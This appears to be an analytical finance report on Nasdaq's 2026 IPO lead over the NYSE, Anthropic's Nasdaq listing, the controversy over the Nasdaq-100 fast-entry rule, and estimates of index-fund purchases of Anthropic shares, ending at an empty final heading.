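Nasdaq IPOs raised about $201.8 billion in 2026 through November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, nearly ten times the $20.8 billion raised in NYSE IPOs. There were 64 IPOs on Nasdaq and 42 on the NYSE, according to Dealogic, a data company whose figures Reuters published that day and the next. The $181 billion gap is the widest since Dealogic began tracking the comparison in 1995, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026). But SpaceX and Anthropic raised more than four fifths of the Nasdaq total, so it is a poor guide to where most companies list.

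### The lead without SpaceX and Anthropic

Subtracting Anthropic's initial $81.34 billion and SpaceX's full $86.25 billion leaves Nasdaq with about $34.2 billion from 62 companies.

| IPOs in 2026, to November 19 | Nasdaq | NYSE | Nasdaq's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $201.8 billion | $20.8 billion | 91% |
| Number of IPOs | 64 | 42 | 60% |
| Amount without SpaceX and Anthropic | $34.2 billion | $20.8 billion | 62% |
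| Number without SpaceX and Anthropic | 62 | 42 | 60% |

Nasdaq still leads in the remaining money raised, but by a smaller margin of about $13 billion. The average IPO was similar in size on both exchanges, at roughly $550 million on Nasdaq and $500 million on the NYSE. The Fast Entry rule can explain little of this smaller lead, because it helps only companies worth about $100 billion or more.

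The subtraction assumes that Dealogic counted SpaceX's over-allotment shares. If it used the initial $75 billion, $45.5 billion would remain on Nasdaq, or 69% of the money raised by everyone else. Anthropic's over-allotment shares probably came too late for Dealogic's count, and including them would lift Nasdaq's total to about $214 billion.

Dealogic's count evidently leaves out special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money first and look for a business to buy later. In its second-quarter accounts, Nasdaq (2026) reported IPOs by 41 operating companies and 90 SPACs in the first half of the year alone, far more in total than Dealogic's 64.

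### Whether Dealogic counts SK Hynix

SK Hynix's $26.5 billion listing in July was not strictly an IPO, so Dealogic may not count it as one. The company sold American depositary receipts, US-traded certificates that represent shares in a foreign company. If Nasdaq's $201.8 billion included SK Hynix, removing it along with SpaceX and Anthropic would leave only $7.7 billion for the other 61 companies, and the NYSE would be well ahead.

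Dealogic's totals probably leave out SK Hynix. Bloomberg counts it as a US IPO, and its running total of US IPOs had reached $160.6 billion by August 19, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it*. That figure also excludes SPACs, as 金融界 noted. Three months later, Dealogic's totals for the two exchanges come to $222.6 billion, or $141.3 billion without Anthropic. The $141.3 billion is $19 billion below Bloomberg's August figure, so Dealogic must omit something large that Bloomberg counts, and SK Hynix is the obvious candidate. Counting SpaceX at its initial $75 billion would account for only $11 billion of the difference.

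Nasdaq's lead among ordinary IPOs is therefore probably real. Counting the SK Hynix sale as an IPO would raise Nasdaq's total without the two giants to about $61 billion.

### How the two exchanges compared before 2026

As recently as 2017, the NYSE's 69 IPOs raised $28.8 billion, while Nasdaq's 86 raised $9.3 billion. Nasdaq then led in six of the eight years from 2018 to 2025. Podder (2021), writing for Reuters, said the NYSE had usually led over the two decades before 2019, except for a handful of years during the dot-com boom.

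Comparisons across these years need care because sources define an IPO differently. Ye, of Dealogic's research team, counted 110 IPOs on Nasdaq and 77 on the NYSE in 2017. Ye also put Nasdaq's finance IPOs that year at $7.6 billion and its healthcare IPOs at $3.6 billion. Together these come to $11.2 billion, more than the $9.3 billion Reuters later gave for the whole exchange. Ye's figures were probably higher because they included SPACs, which data companies usually class as finance.

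Including SPACs can greatly widen the gap between Nasdaq and the NYSE in IPO proceeds. Sen reported for Reuters that IPOs in the first half of 2025 raised $21.3 billion on Nasdaq and $8.7 billion on the NYSE, including SPACs. Without SPACs, the totals were $9 billion and $7.8 billion. In the first half of 2024, the NYSE led by $11.5 billion to $6.1 billion.

In December 2025, the New York Stock Exchange (2025) announced that it had listed seven of the year's ten largest IPOs and led in large technology IPOs, with nearly 70% of the proceeds. Its examples included the design-software company Figma and the payments company Klarna. Both exchanges choose measures that favor them, but the NYSE's lead in large technology IPOs suggests that large technology companies had not already settled on Nasdaq before 2026.

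Nasdaq attracted larger companies in 2026. In the first half of 2025, its average IPO, excluding SPACs, raised about $114 million, compared with $520 million on the NYSE. In 2026, Nasdaq's average was about $550 million even without SpaceX and Anthropic. But the number of operating companies holding IPOs on Nasdaq fell from 83 in the first half of 2025 to 41 in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, Nasdaq had 46 IPOs, including SPACs, down from 76 a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq IPOs Fall to 46 as Issuers Reconsider Listing Timing* (2026).

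The NYSE's share of IPOs by number rose from 16% in the first half of 2025 to 40% in 2026, but its share of the money raised fell from 46% to 9% because it lost the very largest listings.

### The largest technology listings of 2026

| Company | Business | First US trading | Exchange | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models | November 19 | Nasdaq | $93.54 billion |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellites and AI | June 12 | Nasdaq | $86.25 billion |
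| SK Hynix | Memory chips | July | Nasdaq | $26.5 billion |
| Cerebras | AI chips | Second quarter | Nasdaq | More than $4.9 billion |

The amounts for Anthropic and SpaceX include their over-allotment options. The figure for Cerebras is a lower limit. Nasdaq called the company's IPO the largest semiconductor IPO ever, which means it raised more than the roughly $4.9 billion that the chip designer Arm raised in 2023.

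By Bloomberg's count, the four largest US IPOs of the year up to mid-September were all on Nasdaq, and Anthropic's listing made it five. The NYSE's 42 IPOs together raised less than SK Hynix alone. The NYSE did better among smaller listings. Nasdaq had seven of the ten largest operating-company IPOs in the second quarter, so the NYSE had at most three.

With so few very large listings, it is hard to say how strong the pattern is. SpaceX, SK Hynix and Anthropic may not have made their decisions independently, since Anthropic's managers and bankers knew where SpaceX had listed and had seen Nasdaq handle its first day. Even if each company had chosen independently, with a 60% chance of picking Nasdaq like the rest of the year's IPOs, all three would have picked it about one time in five, so the run would not be unusual.

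### Companies that moved from one exchange to the other

IPO totals omit companies that switch exchanges, since a switch raises no money. Nasdaq's biggest gain from a switch was Walmart. Bloomberg Law's *Walmart Jumps to Nasdaq in Biggest Exchange Transfer on Record* (2025) reported that the company, listed on the NYSE since 1972, would begin trading on Nasdaq on December 9, 2025. Walmart was worth about $852 billion at the time and was the NYSE's fourth-largest listing, according to Saini, Tabassum and Sen of Reuters.

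Two more large companies, Hilton and General Motors, announced moves to Nasdaq within the following year. Hilton scheduled its switch for November 5, 2026, and General Motors for November 17 (Brady, 2026, *Why GM and Hilton are ditching the NYSE for Nasdaq*). Like Walmart, both presented the move as a sign of their commitment to technology.

Companies also moved from Nasdaq to the NYSE. The drugmaker AstraZeneca did so in February 2026, in what the *NYSE Content Update* (2026) described as the largest transfer by market value in the exchange's 234-year history. The food company Kraft Heinz and the media company Skydance also switched. All three had belonged to the Nasdaq-100 at some point, according to Brady, so eligibility for the index evidently was not enough to keep them.

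*Nine Listings Transfer to the NYSE in 2026* (2026), a New York Stock Exchange press release from November 12, valued the year's arrivals at $500 billion in total. That total does not subtract departures such as General Motors and Hilton. The total also starts in January, three weeks after Walmart, which was worth more than all nine arrivals combined, left the NYSE.

An NYSE spokesperson told Brady that companies leaving for the Nasdaq-100 had ended up with lower valuations and more volatile shares, and that this was why so much value had moved to the NYSE. The evidence is thin. It apparently covers 21 companies over 40 years and compares their valuations with those of similar companies. A company that changes exchanges is often changing in other ways too, so a later fall in its valuation may have little to do with the exchange.

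Overall, the transfers favor Nasdaq much less than the IPO totals do. They are also weaker evidence about Anthropic, because a company that switches exchanges already has a market price and settled shareholders, while Anthropic was choosing an exchange for its IPO.

### What a listing earns an exchange

An exchange earns little directly from a listing. For 2026, the NYSE charges an annual fee of $0.00131 per share, with a minimum of $84,000 for a company's main class of shares, according to *NYSE Tweaks Listing Manual*. A yearly cap keeps very large companies from paying in proportion to their size.

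Nasdaq's accounts support the same conclusion. In the second quarter of 2026, its data and listing services brought in $217 million, and it had about 3,400 listings, not counting exchange-traded funds and similar products. Even if all of that revenue had come from those listings, the average would be only about $64,000 each for the quarter.

Exchanges also spend money to win listings. The NYSE offers eligible companies products and services, and its listing manual gives their approximate annual value. Nasdaq's marketing and advertising costs rose from $14 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $24 million in the second quarter of 2026, which Nasdaq attributed to a stronger IPO market.

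Trading brings in more, but Nasdaq competes with other exchanges for it and pays out much of the revenue. Its market services division, which also covers options and its Nordic exchanges, took in $1.37 billion in the second quarter. It paid out about three quarters of that, mainly in rebates to the firms that send it orders, and kept $340 million. Nasdaq's exchanges handled only 14.7% of US share volume in the quarter, including shares listed on other exchanges.

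A listing protects an exchange's closing auction better than any other part of its trading, and the auction can be very large on days when index funds all have to trade. When FTSE Russell rebalanced its indices in June, Nasdaq's closing auction executed 4.6 billion shares worth $334 billion in 1.6 seconds. Nasdaq does not report its income from the auction separately, so its accounts cannot show how much Anthropic's shares will add.

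Indices have been the fastest-growing of these businesses. Funds pay Nasdaq for the right to follow its indices, usually in proportion to the money they manage.

| Nasdaq's revenue | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and listing services | $198 million | $217 million | 10% |
| Indices | $196 million | $271 million | 38% |
| Market services, after rebates and fees | $306 million | $340 million | 11% |

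By the third quarter, Nasdaq's index revenue had reached $286 million, nearly as much as the $309 million from market services, according to secwatch.observer's *Nasdaq Q3 2026 revenue rises 13% to $1.48B* (2026). Exchange-traded products that track its indices held $1.16 trillion at that point.

Anthropic's entry into the Nasdaq-100 will increase this revenue only if the index attracts or keeps more money with Anthropic in it, or if Anthropic's shares outperform the ones they displace. Entry alone doesn't change a fund's size or its licence fee, because the fund sells some of its other holdings to buy Anthropic. At the second quarter's rates, Nasdaq earned at most a little over $1 a year for each $1,000 in these products. That figure is an upper limit because Nasdaq's index revenue also includes other licences, such as those for futures. An extra $10 billion in the funds would bring in around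 $10 million a year.

That is still far more than a listing fee, and Nasdaq's potential loss is larger than its potential gain. An index of leading technology companies would be a weaker product without SpaceX and Anthropic, and investors could move their money to a rival index that included them. The NYSE has no comparable index business, so it did not share this reason to want Anthropic. However, Nasdaq's strong motive does not show why Anthropic chose it.

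### The listings still to be won

After Anthropic's debut, Deccan Chronicle reported that two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters NYSE executives were under growing pressure to win the next giant IPO. The most valuable candidate is OpenAI, which raised $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation in March 2026 and had filed confidentially for an IPO by August.

Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI in an interview on September 11, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). He said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public," and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. Asked whether the company now had 2027 in mind, Altman answered, "I would say not 2026." The headline *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) is more definite than his answer, which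 left the date open.

Safety may not have been the only reason. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay until 2027. It said a major consideration was SpaceX's IPO, after which SpaceX's shares rose and then fell sharply. Bloomberg also reported in August that OpenAI was considering 2027.

Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, says some smaller companies have postponed their IPOs until early 2027 to give investors time to absorb Anthropic's. Those offerings will give a better picture of where ordinary companies prefer to list. But if OpenAI raises as much as Anthropic did, the exchange it chooses will probably raise more money than the other in the year it lists, wherever other companies go. Excluding SpaceX and Anthropic, all the 2026 IPOs that Dealogic counted on the two exchanges raised about $55 billion.

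## What the parties and analysts have said about why Nasdaq won

Anthropic does not appear to have given a public reason for choosing Nasdaq. It published its prospectus on October 26, and its announcement names the exchange and the ticker in a single sentence (Anthropic, 2026). The cover of the prospectus describes the company's share classes, its founders' votes and its public purpose at length, but mentions Nasdaq only to say that Anthropic has applied to list there and counts as a controlled company under the exchange's rules. Neither text mentions the Nasdaq-100, and Anthropic's executives do not seem to have discussed the choice in interviews.

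This silence is weak evidence about the motive, because Anthropic would probably have kept quiet even if index entry had decided its choice. Federal rules require a company to name its exchange in the prospectus but not to explain the choice. They also restrict how a company can promote its shares outside the prospectus before a sale, so an executive who talked up future purchases by index funds might have broken them.

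Some commentators have been more confident than their evidence justifies. In a December 6 newsletter post titled *AI*, Parekh (2026) wrote that Anthropic "was counting on these forced buyers all along", referring to index funds, but cited only an earlier issue of the same newsletter.

### Index access

Owen Lau, an analyst who covers exchange companies, called Nasdaq's indices "probably the major reason" it won. Lau does not sell listings, so he has less at stake in the explanation than Nasdaq's executives do, but he was judging as an outsider.

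*SpaceX leans towards Nasdaq listing in potential record-breaking IPO*, a March 2026 Reuters report by Sen and Wang, explained how index funds can benefit a company's insiders. The funds broaden the group of shareholders and make the shares easier to trade, so executives and early investors may be able to sell large blocks after a lockup with less effect on the price. Index funds buy shares on the market after the IPO, so their money goes to the sellers rather than the company, but the company can gain indirectly because investors may pay more in the IPO if they expect index funds to buy later.

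In November 2025, Goldman Sachs bankers told a private conference that the big technology offerings ahead would have to rely heavily on individual investors and passive funds, most of which are index funds. They said these groups made up around 70% of the investor base of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. The Information reported this in *How Nasdaq Turned Its Index Into a Listings Weapon*, a June article that Parekh (2026) quoted at length. Goldman was one of the two lead underwriters of Anthropic's IPO a year later, so Anthropic almost certainly heard the case for index entry, though that case may not have been decisive.

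Karen Snow, Nasdaq's former global head of listings, ranked the index lower than Lau did as a reason to list. She told The Information that it "would be one of the top five reasons you'd list on Nasdaq" and that it "can actually move the stock". Snow worked at Nasdaq from 2019 to 2024, when new listings had to wait much longer to join the index. After the 2026 changes, the index mattered more to a very large company than it had to most of the companies she dealt with.

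DealStreetAsia's *Nasdaq beats NYSE in first-half listings, buoyed by blockbuster IPOs*, a Reuters story from July 2025, reported that some companies that switched from the NYSE that year had cited the appeal of the Nasdaq-100. Ten companies with a combined value of $271.4 billion had switched in six months, including the tissue maker Kimberly-Clark and Reuters' parent company, Thomson Reuters. The companies' own statements are better evidence than an outsider's inference, although companies have little reason to mention motives that would embarrass their new exchange. The statements also show that the index attracted companies before Fast Entry existed.

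### SpaceX's condition

SpaceX is the best-documented case of a company bargaining over entry to the Nasdaq-100. Four people familiar with the company's thinking told Sen and Wang in March 2026 that it was leaning towards Nasdaq. Two of them said SpaceX had made early entry to the index a condition of listing there. SpaceX did not respond to Reuters. The NYSE was still competing for the listing then, and SpaceX had not told either exchange of a decision.

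Nasdaq adopted the new rules on March 30, and SpaceX submitted its draft prospectus the next day. The timing is consistent with a bargain, but it doesn't show which side acted first. Nasdaq had opened its consultation on February 2, a month before the Reuters report, and The Information reported that Nasdaq began thinking about the changes around November 2025. Reuters also reported in February that SpaceX's advisers had contacted index owners, including Nasdaq, about joining their indexes sooner than usual. SpaceX may have asked for the rule, or it may have seen the proposal and made its listing depend on Nasdaq adopting it.

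Anthropic, by contrast, probably had no need to make early entry to the index a condition. The new rules took effect on May 1, a month before Anthropic submitted its own draft and more than four months before reporters learned of its choice. Anthropic probably chose after May 1, when it could have early entry without asking for it. The public record is therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic cared about the index.

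Anthropic could also see how the rule worked before committing. In early June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that investors would have seen the new index rules "in action" with SpaceX by the time Anthropic and OpenAI listed. SpaceX entered the Nasdaq-100 on July 7, two months before the reports about Anthropic.

SpaceX, a company of similar size listing in the same year and facing the same 12-month wait for the S&P 500, thought early entry was worth bargaining for. That makes it more likely that Anthropic valued early entry too. The evidence would be stronger if the two people who described the condition had also said what SpaceX would have done without it.

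### Marketing, business ties and reputation

Adena Friedman, Nasdaq's chief executive, gives a broader explanation than Lau, citing Nasdaq's marketing and investor-relations services as well as its index business. Investor relations means keeping shareholders and analysts informed, which a company going public needs to learn quickly.

Friedman also has a commercial interest in promoting Nasdaq's services to companies. Nasdaq's listings, data, indices and corporate software belong to one division, which earned $621 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). About a fifth of that came from products other than indices, data and listings, including software for investor-relations departments. Critics accuse Nasdaq of using the index to lure companies, which gives her a second reason to mention these services. The services may well have helped, but the NYSE offers companies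 its own package of services, and neither exchange has said what it offered Anthropic.

Speaking at the Economic Club of Washington in March, Friedman emphasized the Nasdaq-100, calling it "the only index in the United States that's tied to where you list". She described Nasdaq as "essentially a 3% to 4% owner" of the companies in the index, through the funds that track it. She declined to discuss Anthropic or OpenAI, but said of listings in general, "We fight for every listing".

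Friedman has also said that Nasdaq is a client of Anthropic. This is a weak commercial motive because Nasdaq is too small a customer to matter much. If Nasdaq spent 1% of its second-quarter net revenue of $1.5 billion on Anthropic's products, the $15 million would be about 0.2% of Anthropic's average quarterly revenue in the first half. The relationship may have helped Nasdaq's managers get to know Anthropic's, but that would give Nasdaq no advantage if the NYSE's owner were also a client, as many large companies are.

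Nasdaq's reputation among technology companies is a more plausible explanation. In recent years Nasdaq has drawn three times as many technology IPOs as the NYSE, raising about twice as much money, according to Dealogic figures cited by The Information. Two of Anthropic's largest shareholders, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent), are listed there, as are Microsoft and Nvidia, which bought shares alongside the IPO. Anthropic's managers may have seen Nasdaq as the normal place to list a company like theirs.

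But Nasdaq had the same reputation when it lost Snap to the NYSE in 2017 and Uber in 2019. According to The Information, it then reworked its pitch to companies to emphasize the chance of joining the index. It later won Airbnb in 2020, Rivian in 2021, Arm in 2023 and the medical supplier Medline in 2025. Reputation alone evidently did not determine where companies listed. These four wins are selected examples and do not prove that the index was decisive, especially since the NYSE, by its own count, won most of the large technology IPOs of 2025.

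### Fees and rules for founder-controlled companies

The difference in listing fees was too small to matter. Anthropic's IPO valuation implies roughly 18 billion shares. Without a cap, the NYSE's annual fee for that many shares would be less than $24 million, or about $1 for every $4,000 the IPO raised. The NYSE's cap makes the fee far lower. Nasdaq's fees are also modest, and regulators limit what exchanges can charge for a listing, as The Information noted.

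The governance rules might seem more important for a company with Anthropic's structure, which Anthropic calls "novel". Class A shares, which the public bought, carry one vote each. The founders have a special share, a trust elects most of the board, and business partners hold non-voting shares. Employees other than the founders have a separate class of shares with votes only on limited matters.

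The two exchanges have almost identical rules for controlled companies and unequal voting rights. Both exempt a controlled company from needing a majority of independent directors and from having independent directors oversee executive pay and board nominations. Neither exempts it from having an independent audit committee, which federal law requires. Both allow a company to go public with unequal voting rights but forbid it from later reducing the votes of existing public shareholders. Anthropic set up its share classes as part of the IPO and disclosed them in advance, so this restriction would not have prevented it from listing on either exchange.

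The NYSE has also accepted a more extreme structure. When Snap listed there in 2017, the shares it sold to the public had no votes. Exchange staff still decide how general rules apply to an unusual company, so one exchange could have given Anthropic more favorable guidance than the other, though there is no sign that this happened.

### The charge that Nasdaq used its index to win listings

Nasdaq's critics and its executives agree that the index attracts companies. They disagree about whether a business that competes for listings should also decide when index funds must buy the companies that list with it. If the funds overpay, the cost falls on their investors, who had no part in choosing the exchange.

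The treasurers of Oregon and Illinois and the comptroller of Maryland, who help oversee public retirement money, made the fullest version of this charge in a June 10 letter to Friedman, *Request for Answers Concerning the Nasdaq-100 Fast-Entry Rule* (Oregon State Treasurer, 2026). They asked how Nasdaq had handled the conflict between its exchange and its index business, whether SpaceX, its advisers or any other company had played a role in developing the rule, and whether Nasdaq had studied the effect on fund investors before adopting it. They wanted Nasdaq to suspend the rule if it had not done such a study.

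The officials argued that index funds following a 15-day rule would buy while underwriters were still allowed to support the price by buying shares. At that stage, investors who think the share is overpriced also have trouble betting against it because few shares are available to borrow. The concern applies less to Anthropic than to SpaceX. When demand is weak, underwriters typically support a share by buying back the extra shares they sold in the IPO. Anthropic's underwriters had already covered those sales by November 20, when they used their whole over-allotment option, and Anthropic enters the index a month later.

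Other critics focused on Nasdaq's incentives. Michael Green, chief market strategist at the fund company Simplify Asset Management, told The Information that Nasdaq's managers were "forced under competitive pressure to do the wrong thing". Ultumus, an index data supplier, wrote that in "a more self-respecting decade, an exchange might have politely declined" SpaceX's reported condition.

There was also a precedent from 2012, when Nasdaq shortened the waiting period so that Facebook could join the index within 90 days. Patrick Healy, who advises companies on negotiating with exchanges and had Facebook as a client, told The Information that Nasdaq did this at Facebook's request.

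The speed of entry is weaker evidence for the charge than it first appears. Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO* says that Nasdaq was the first index owner to consider a faster route for very large IPOs. But FTSE Russell then adopted an even shorter wait, and its owner, the London Stock Exchange Group, runs no American exchange where SpaceX or Anthropic could have listed. An index owner evidently can have other reasons to add giant companies quickly, such as keeping its index close to the market that investors want to follow.

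Nasdaq's treatment of small floats fits the charge better. According to The Information, Nasdaq was the only major index owner to give SpaceX more weight than its tradable shares would justify. Extra weight makes funds buy more of a company's shares, which is attractive to a company choosing an exchange. There is also an innocent explanation, and it and the charge may both be true. The Nasdaq-100 used to count all of each member's listed shares, so counting three times the float brought it closer to its rivals' method.

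Finance economists have been skeptical that fast entry benefits investors. *Passive Support?*, a Kent Clark Center poll of academic experts, asked whether fast entry for extremely large IPOs, without a float requirement, would make index-fund investors measurably better off. With answers weighted by confidence, 19% agreed, 43% disagreed and 36% were uncertain. In a comment on the poll, Campbell Harvey of Duke University warned that Nasdaq's approach to float would leave index funds "chasing limited float" and could distort prices. The panel did broadly think that fast entry fit the spirit of passive investing.

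### Nasdaq's reply

Nelson Griggs, Nasdaq's president, told Bloomberg that Nasdaq broke no rules by changing the index's rules, according to Benzinga. He is probably right, because American index owners largely set and enforce their own rules, with much less oversight than exchanges. But this does not answer the critics' main complaint, which is about Nasdaq's motives.

Nasdaq executives have a better argument about the purpose of the index, which is that very large companies belong in it. An index of the biggest non-financial companies on Nasdaq is misleading if it leaves out, for a year, a company worth more than a trillion dollars. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution accepted part of this argument in the Kent Clark Center poll. He was uncertain about the overall question but said that the move "makes the index better as information".

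*States challenge Nasdaq, FTSE Russell for fast-tracking SpaceX* (Reuters, 2026) reports a fuller reply to the officials' letter from a Nasdaq spokesman. He said that companies now stay private longer, list at a larger scale and have more complex share structures. He added that Nasdaq had consulted the public and had not designed the changes "for any single company". This does not rule out that Nasdaq designed them for a group of companies. Sen and Wang reported in March that Nasdaq intended the proposal to attract highly valued private companies, and they named SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples.

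Friedman has also said that the index staff "did their work independently" of the exchange. This is compatible with her use of the index as a selling point, since the staff could have known which rules would help the listings team without taking instructions from it. The officials had asked what safeguards separate the two businesses and whether Nasdaq's board was involved, but the reply that Reuters published addressed neither question. Nasdaq did not suspend the rule, and SpaceX joined the index less than four weeks after the letter.

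Friedman's final defense was that investors who dislike an index can move to another. That is easy in a brokerage account but harder in a workplace retirement plan that offers only a few funds. Many of the savers the officials had in mind are in such plans.

Even if the critics are right about Nasdaq's motives, that doesn't establish why Anthropic chose it. Nasdaq could have written the rule to attract Anthropic and then won the listing because of its marketing, its reputation or an executive's personal preference.

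### The NYSE's position

The NYSE could not match the index offer. It has an index of its 100 largest US stocks, so Friedman was not strictly correct to call the Nasdaq-100 the only American index tied to a listing. But far fewer investors follow the NYSE's index, as Sen and Wang noted, so a fast-entry rule for it would have led to little buying. The NYSE could not have built a comparable following in time for Anthropic. The Nasdaq-100 has had a large fund tracking it since 1999, yet such funds still held only about $100 billion in total in 2017, compared with more than $800 billion now.

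The NYSE has questioned whether joining the Nasdaq-100 is worth much, citing the valuations and volatility of companies that left the NYSE to join it. Even if the NYSE is right, that does little to reduce the appeal of index funds to employees and early investors who want to sell within a year or so of the IPO. Leodex's *Nasdaq cuts Nasdaq-100 entry to 15 trading days, chasing mega-cap IPOs* says in general terms that the NYSE has expressed public skepticism about the new rules.

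The reported pressure on NYSE executives to win the next giant IPO suggests that people around the exchange took the loss seriously, but it doesn't show why they thought it had happened. Sen and Wang's sources established that the NYSE was still in contention for SpaceX in March. Neither exchange has said whether the NYSE came close to winning Anthropic's listing.

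## Estimates of how much Anthropic stock index funds will buy

Published estimates of how much funds that track the Nasdaq-100 will spend on Anthropic's shares range from $4.6 billion to $12.7 billion. The calculation is short, but analysts can reasonably disagree about its inputs, and they probably disagree most about how much money tracks the index.

### The calculation

Index-fund buying depends on two quantities:

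*Index-fund buying = money following the index × Anthropic's weight*

*Anthropic's weight = Anthropic's counted value ÷ counted value of the whole index, including Anthropic*

Nasdaq's low-float adjustment would count Anthropic at three times the value of its float. At the closing price of $121.04 on December 3, the 1.127 billion shares sold in the IPO were worth $136 billion, so the counted value would be about $409 billion.

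If the index totals $40 trillion, Anthropic's weight is just over 1%, and funds with $800 billion have to buy $8.2 billion of its shares. The total changes with its members' share prices, and Nasdaq will recalculate it for the December review, so the table gives results for three round totals. It also shows two figures for the money following the index, because sources disagree about that too.

| Counted value of the whole index | Anthropic's weight | Buying if $800 billion follows the index | Buying if $1.4 trillion follows it |
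|---|---|---|---|
| $30 trillion | 1.36% | $10.9 billion | $19.1 billion |
| $40 trillion | 1.02% | $8.2 billion | $14.3 billion |
| $50 trillion | 0.82% | $6.5 billion | $11.5 billion |

Anthropic's share price has little effect on how many shares the funds need. Funds with $800 billion tracking a $40 trillion index own 2% of the shares the index counts for each company. The index counts 3.38 billion Anthropic shares (three times the float), so the funds need about 68 million, or 6% of the float. If the price doubles, the funds need twice as much money to buy roughly the same number of shares. Estimates made on different days are therefore easier to compare in shares than in dollars.

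### Which shares count

An estimate made before the IPO closed on November 20 may have used only the 980 million shares in the initial sale. At $121.04 a share, that float gives a counted value of $356 billion. The underwriters bought the over-allotment shares in time for Nasdaq to count them, which raises the counted value by 15%.

The 313 million Class N shares that Anthropic sold privately to its corporate partners would add another 28%, but they probably don't count toward the float yet because they are unlisted. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

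Class N shares probably also explain why some published valuations imply about 13 billion total shares and others nearly 18 billion. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) uses the higher count to value Anthropic at about $2 trillion at its first trade, while MarketWatch used the lower one. The gap of almost five billion shares is close to the combined stakes of Amazon and Google, which owned about 29% of the company, and the prospectus describes Class N holders as mainly strategic business partners, so the lower count probably covers only Class A. Anthropic's index weight is the same on either count.

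A more important uncertainty is whether Nasdaq's float includes the shares that employees could sell on the first day. 中财网's *Anthropic纳入纳指100 被动买入或远不及预期* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, says the lockup release on December 15 will increase the number of tradable shares by about 20%. The release covers up to 303 million shares, 27% of the number sold in the IPO. A 20% increase would imply that about 1.5 billion shares can already trade, which would raise every dollar figure in the table by about a third. But 中财网 may have divided the new shares by the float after the release, which gives 21%.

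### How much money follows the index

The usual figure of more than $800 billion covers investment products that follow the Nasdaq-100. Shortly before SpaceX's listing in June, CME Group put the total at about $1.4 trillion because it also counted futures, options and products such as annuities whose returns depend on the index.

A futures contract can lead someone to buy shares even though it holds none itself. A bank that promises a client the return on the Nasdaq-100 usually protects itself by owning the shares in the index, so it has to buy Anthropic shares when the company joins. Other contracts lead to no purchases, for example when the seller wants to bet against the index or when two contracts held by the same bank cancel out. The $1.4 trillion is therefore better read as an upper limit on the money that will buy shares. CME Group also sells Nasdaq-100 futures, so it has some interest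 in a measure that includes them.

### Why the published estimates differ

The highest estimate comes from JPMorgan analyst Min Moon, according to 金融界's *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026). In a note on December 1, JPMorgan forecast that index funds would buy about $12.7 billion of Anthropic's shares, the most for any company joining in the review. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic pourrait intégrer le Nasdaq 100 en décembre* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expected the whole review to generate about $83 billion of trades and replace at least five companies. Other articles round the $12.7 billion estimate to "more than $12 billion".

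Inquisitr puts the purchases at roughly $6 billion, which it attributes to market estimates cited by the financial site Investing.com. About $4.5 billion of that would come from the Invesco QQQ Trust, a fund that follows the index. 中财网 also reports about $6 billion and attributes it to unnamed institutions that expect Anthropic to start with an index weight of around 0.8%. Purchases of $6 billion at a 0.8% weight imply that about $750 billion follows the index, which is close to the usual figure.

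The lowest estimate, $4.6 billion, is from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. Faisal relays it without a date or a method.

The next table converts the three estimates into shares. The share price used for JPMorgan's estimate is the one ABC Bourse displayed with its report. The price used for Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate is about $92, which is what the shares cost in late November by Faisal's figures. That date is a guess at when Bloomberg Intelligence made its estimate.

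| Estimate | Amount | Price assumed | Shares | Part of the IPO shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | $4.6 billion | $92 | 50 million | 4% |
| Cited by Investing.com | $6 billion | $121 | 50 million | 4% |
| JPMorgan | $12.7 billion | $106 | 120 million | 11% |

If that guess about the date is right, the two lower estimates are for the same purchase at different prices. Bloomberg Intelligence may instead have counted fewer funds, since its total nearly matches Investing.com's figure for QQQ alone.

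The most likely explanation for JPMorgan's higher estimate is that the bank counted more money as following the Nasdaq-100. If only $800 billion follows the index, spending $12.7 billion on Anthropic requires a weight of 1.6%, twice what 中财网 reports. If $1.4 trillion does, the required weight is 0.9%, which removes most of the disagreement. A larger float could explain some of the rest. The share price can't explain the higher estimate, because the shares were cheaper on December 1 than when the $6 billion estimate appeared. Purchases by funds that follow MSCI's or FTSE Russell's indices can't explain it either, because reports describe all three estimates as covering the Nasdaq-100.

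Two rough checks support JPMorgan's figure. In Nasdaq's example of a low-float company, funds buy about a tenth of the float. Parekh estimates the expected buying when SpaceX joined the index at about $8.5 billion, roughly a tenth of what investors paid for the shares in its IPO. But neither check shows that $800 billion of funds would buy that much, because both figures may include the same derivatives.

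Anthropic lists JPMorgan among the banks that ran the order book for its IPO, so the bank had some interest in the shares doing well. That is a reason for caution, but an analyst has little to gain from being wrong by half, and the forecast can soon be checked publicly because QQQ publishes its holdings every trading day. If the $4.5 billion figure is right, the fund should own about 37 million Anthropic shares when the index changes. A much larger holding would suggest that the lower estimates used too small a weight or float, while a holding near 37 million would leave derivatives as the main explanation for JPMorgan's total.

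Until then, about $6 billion seems a reasonable estimate for purchases by the funds alone at a price near $121, and about $12 billion for purchases by the funds and the banks behind index derivatives together.

### Trading volume and the December 15 lockup release

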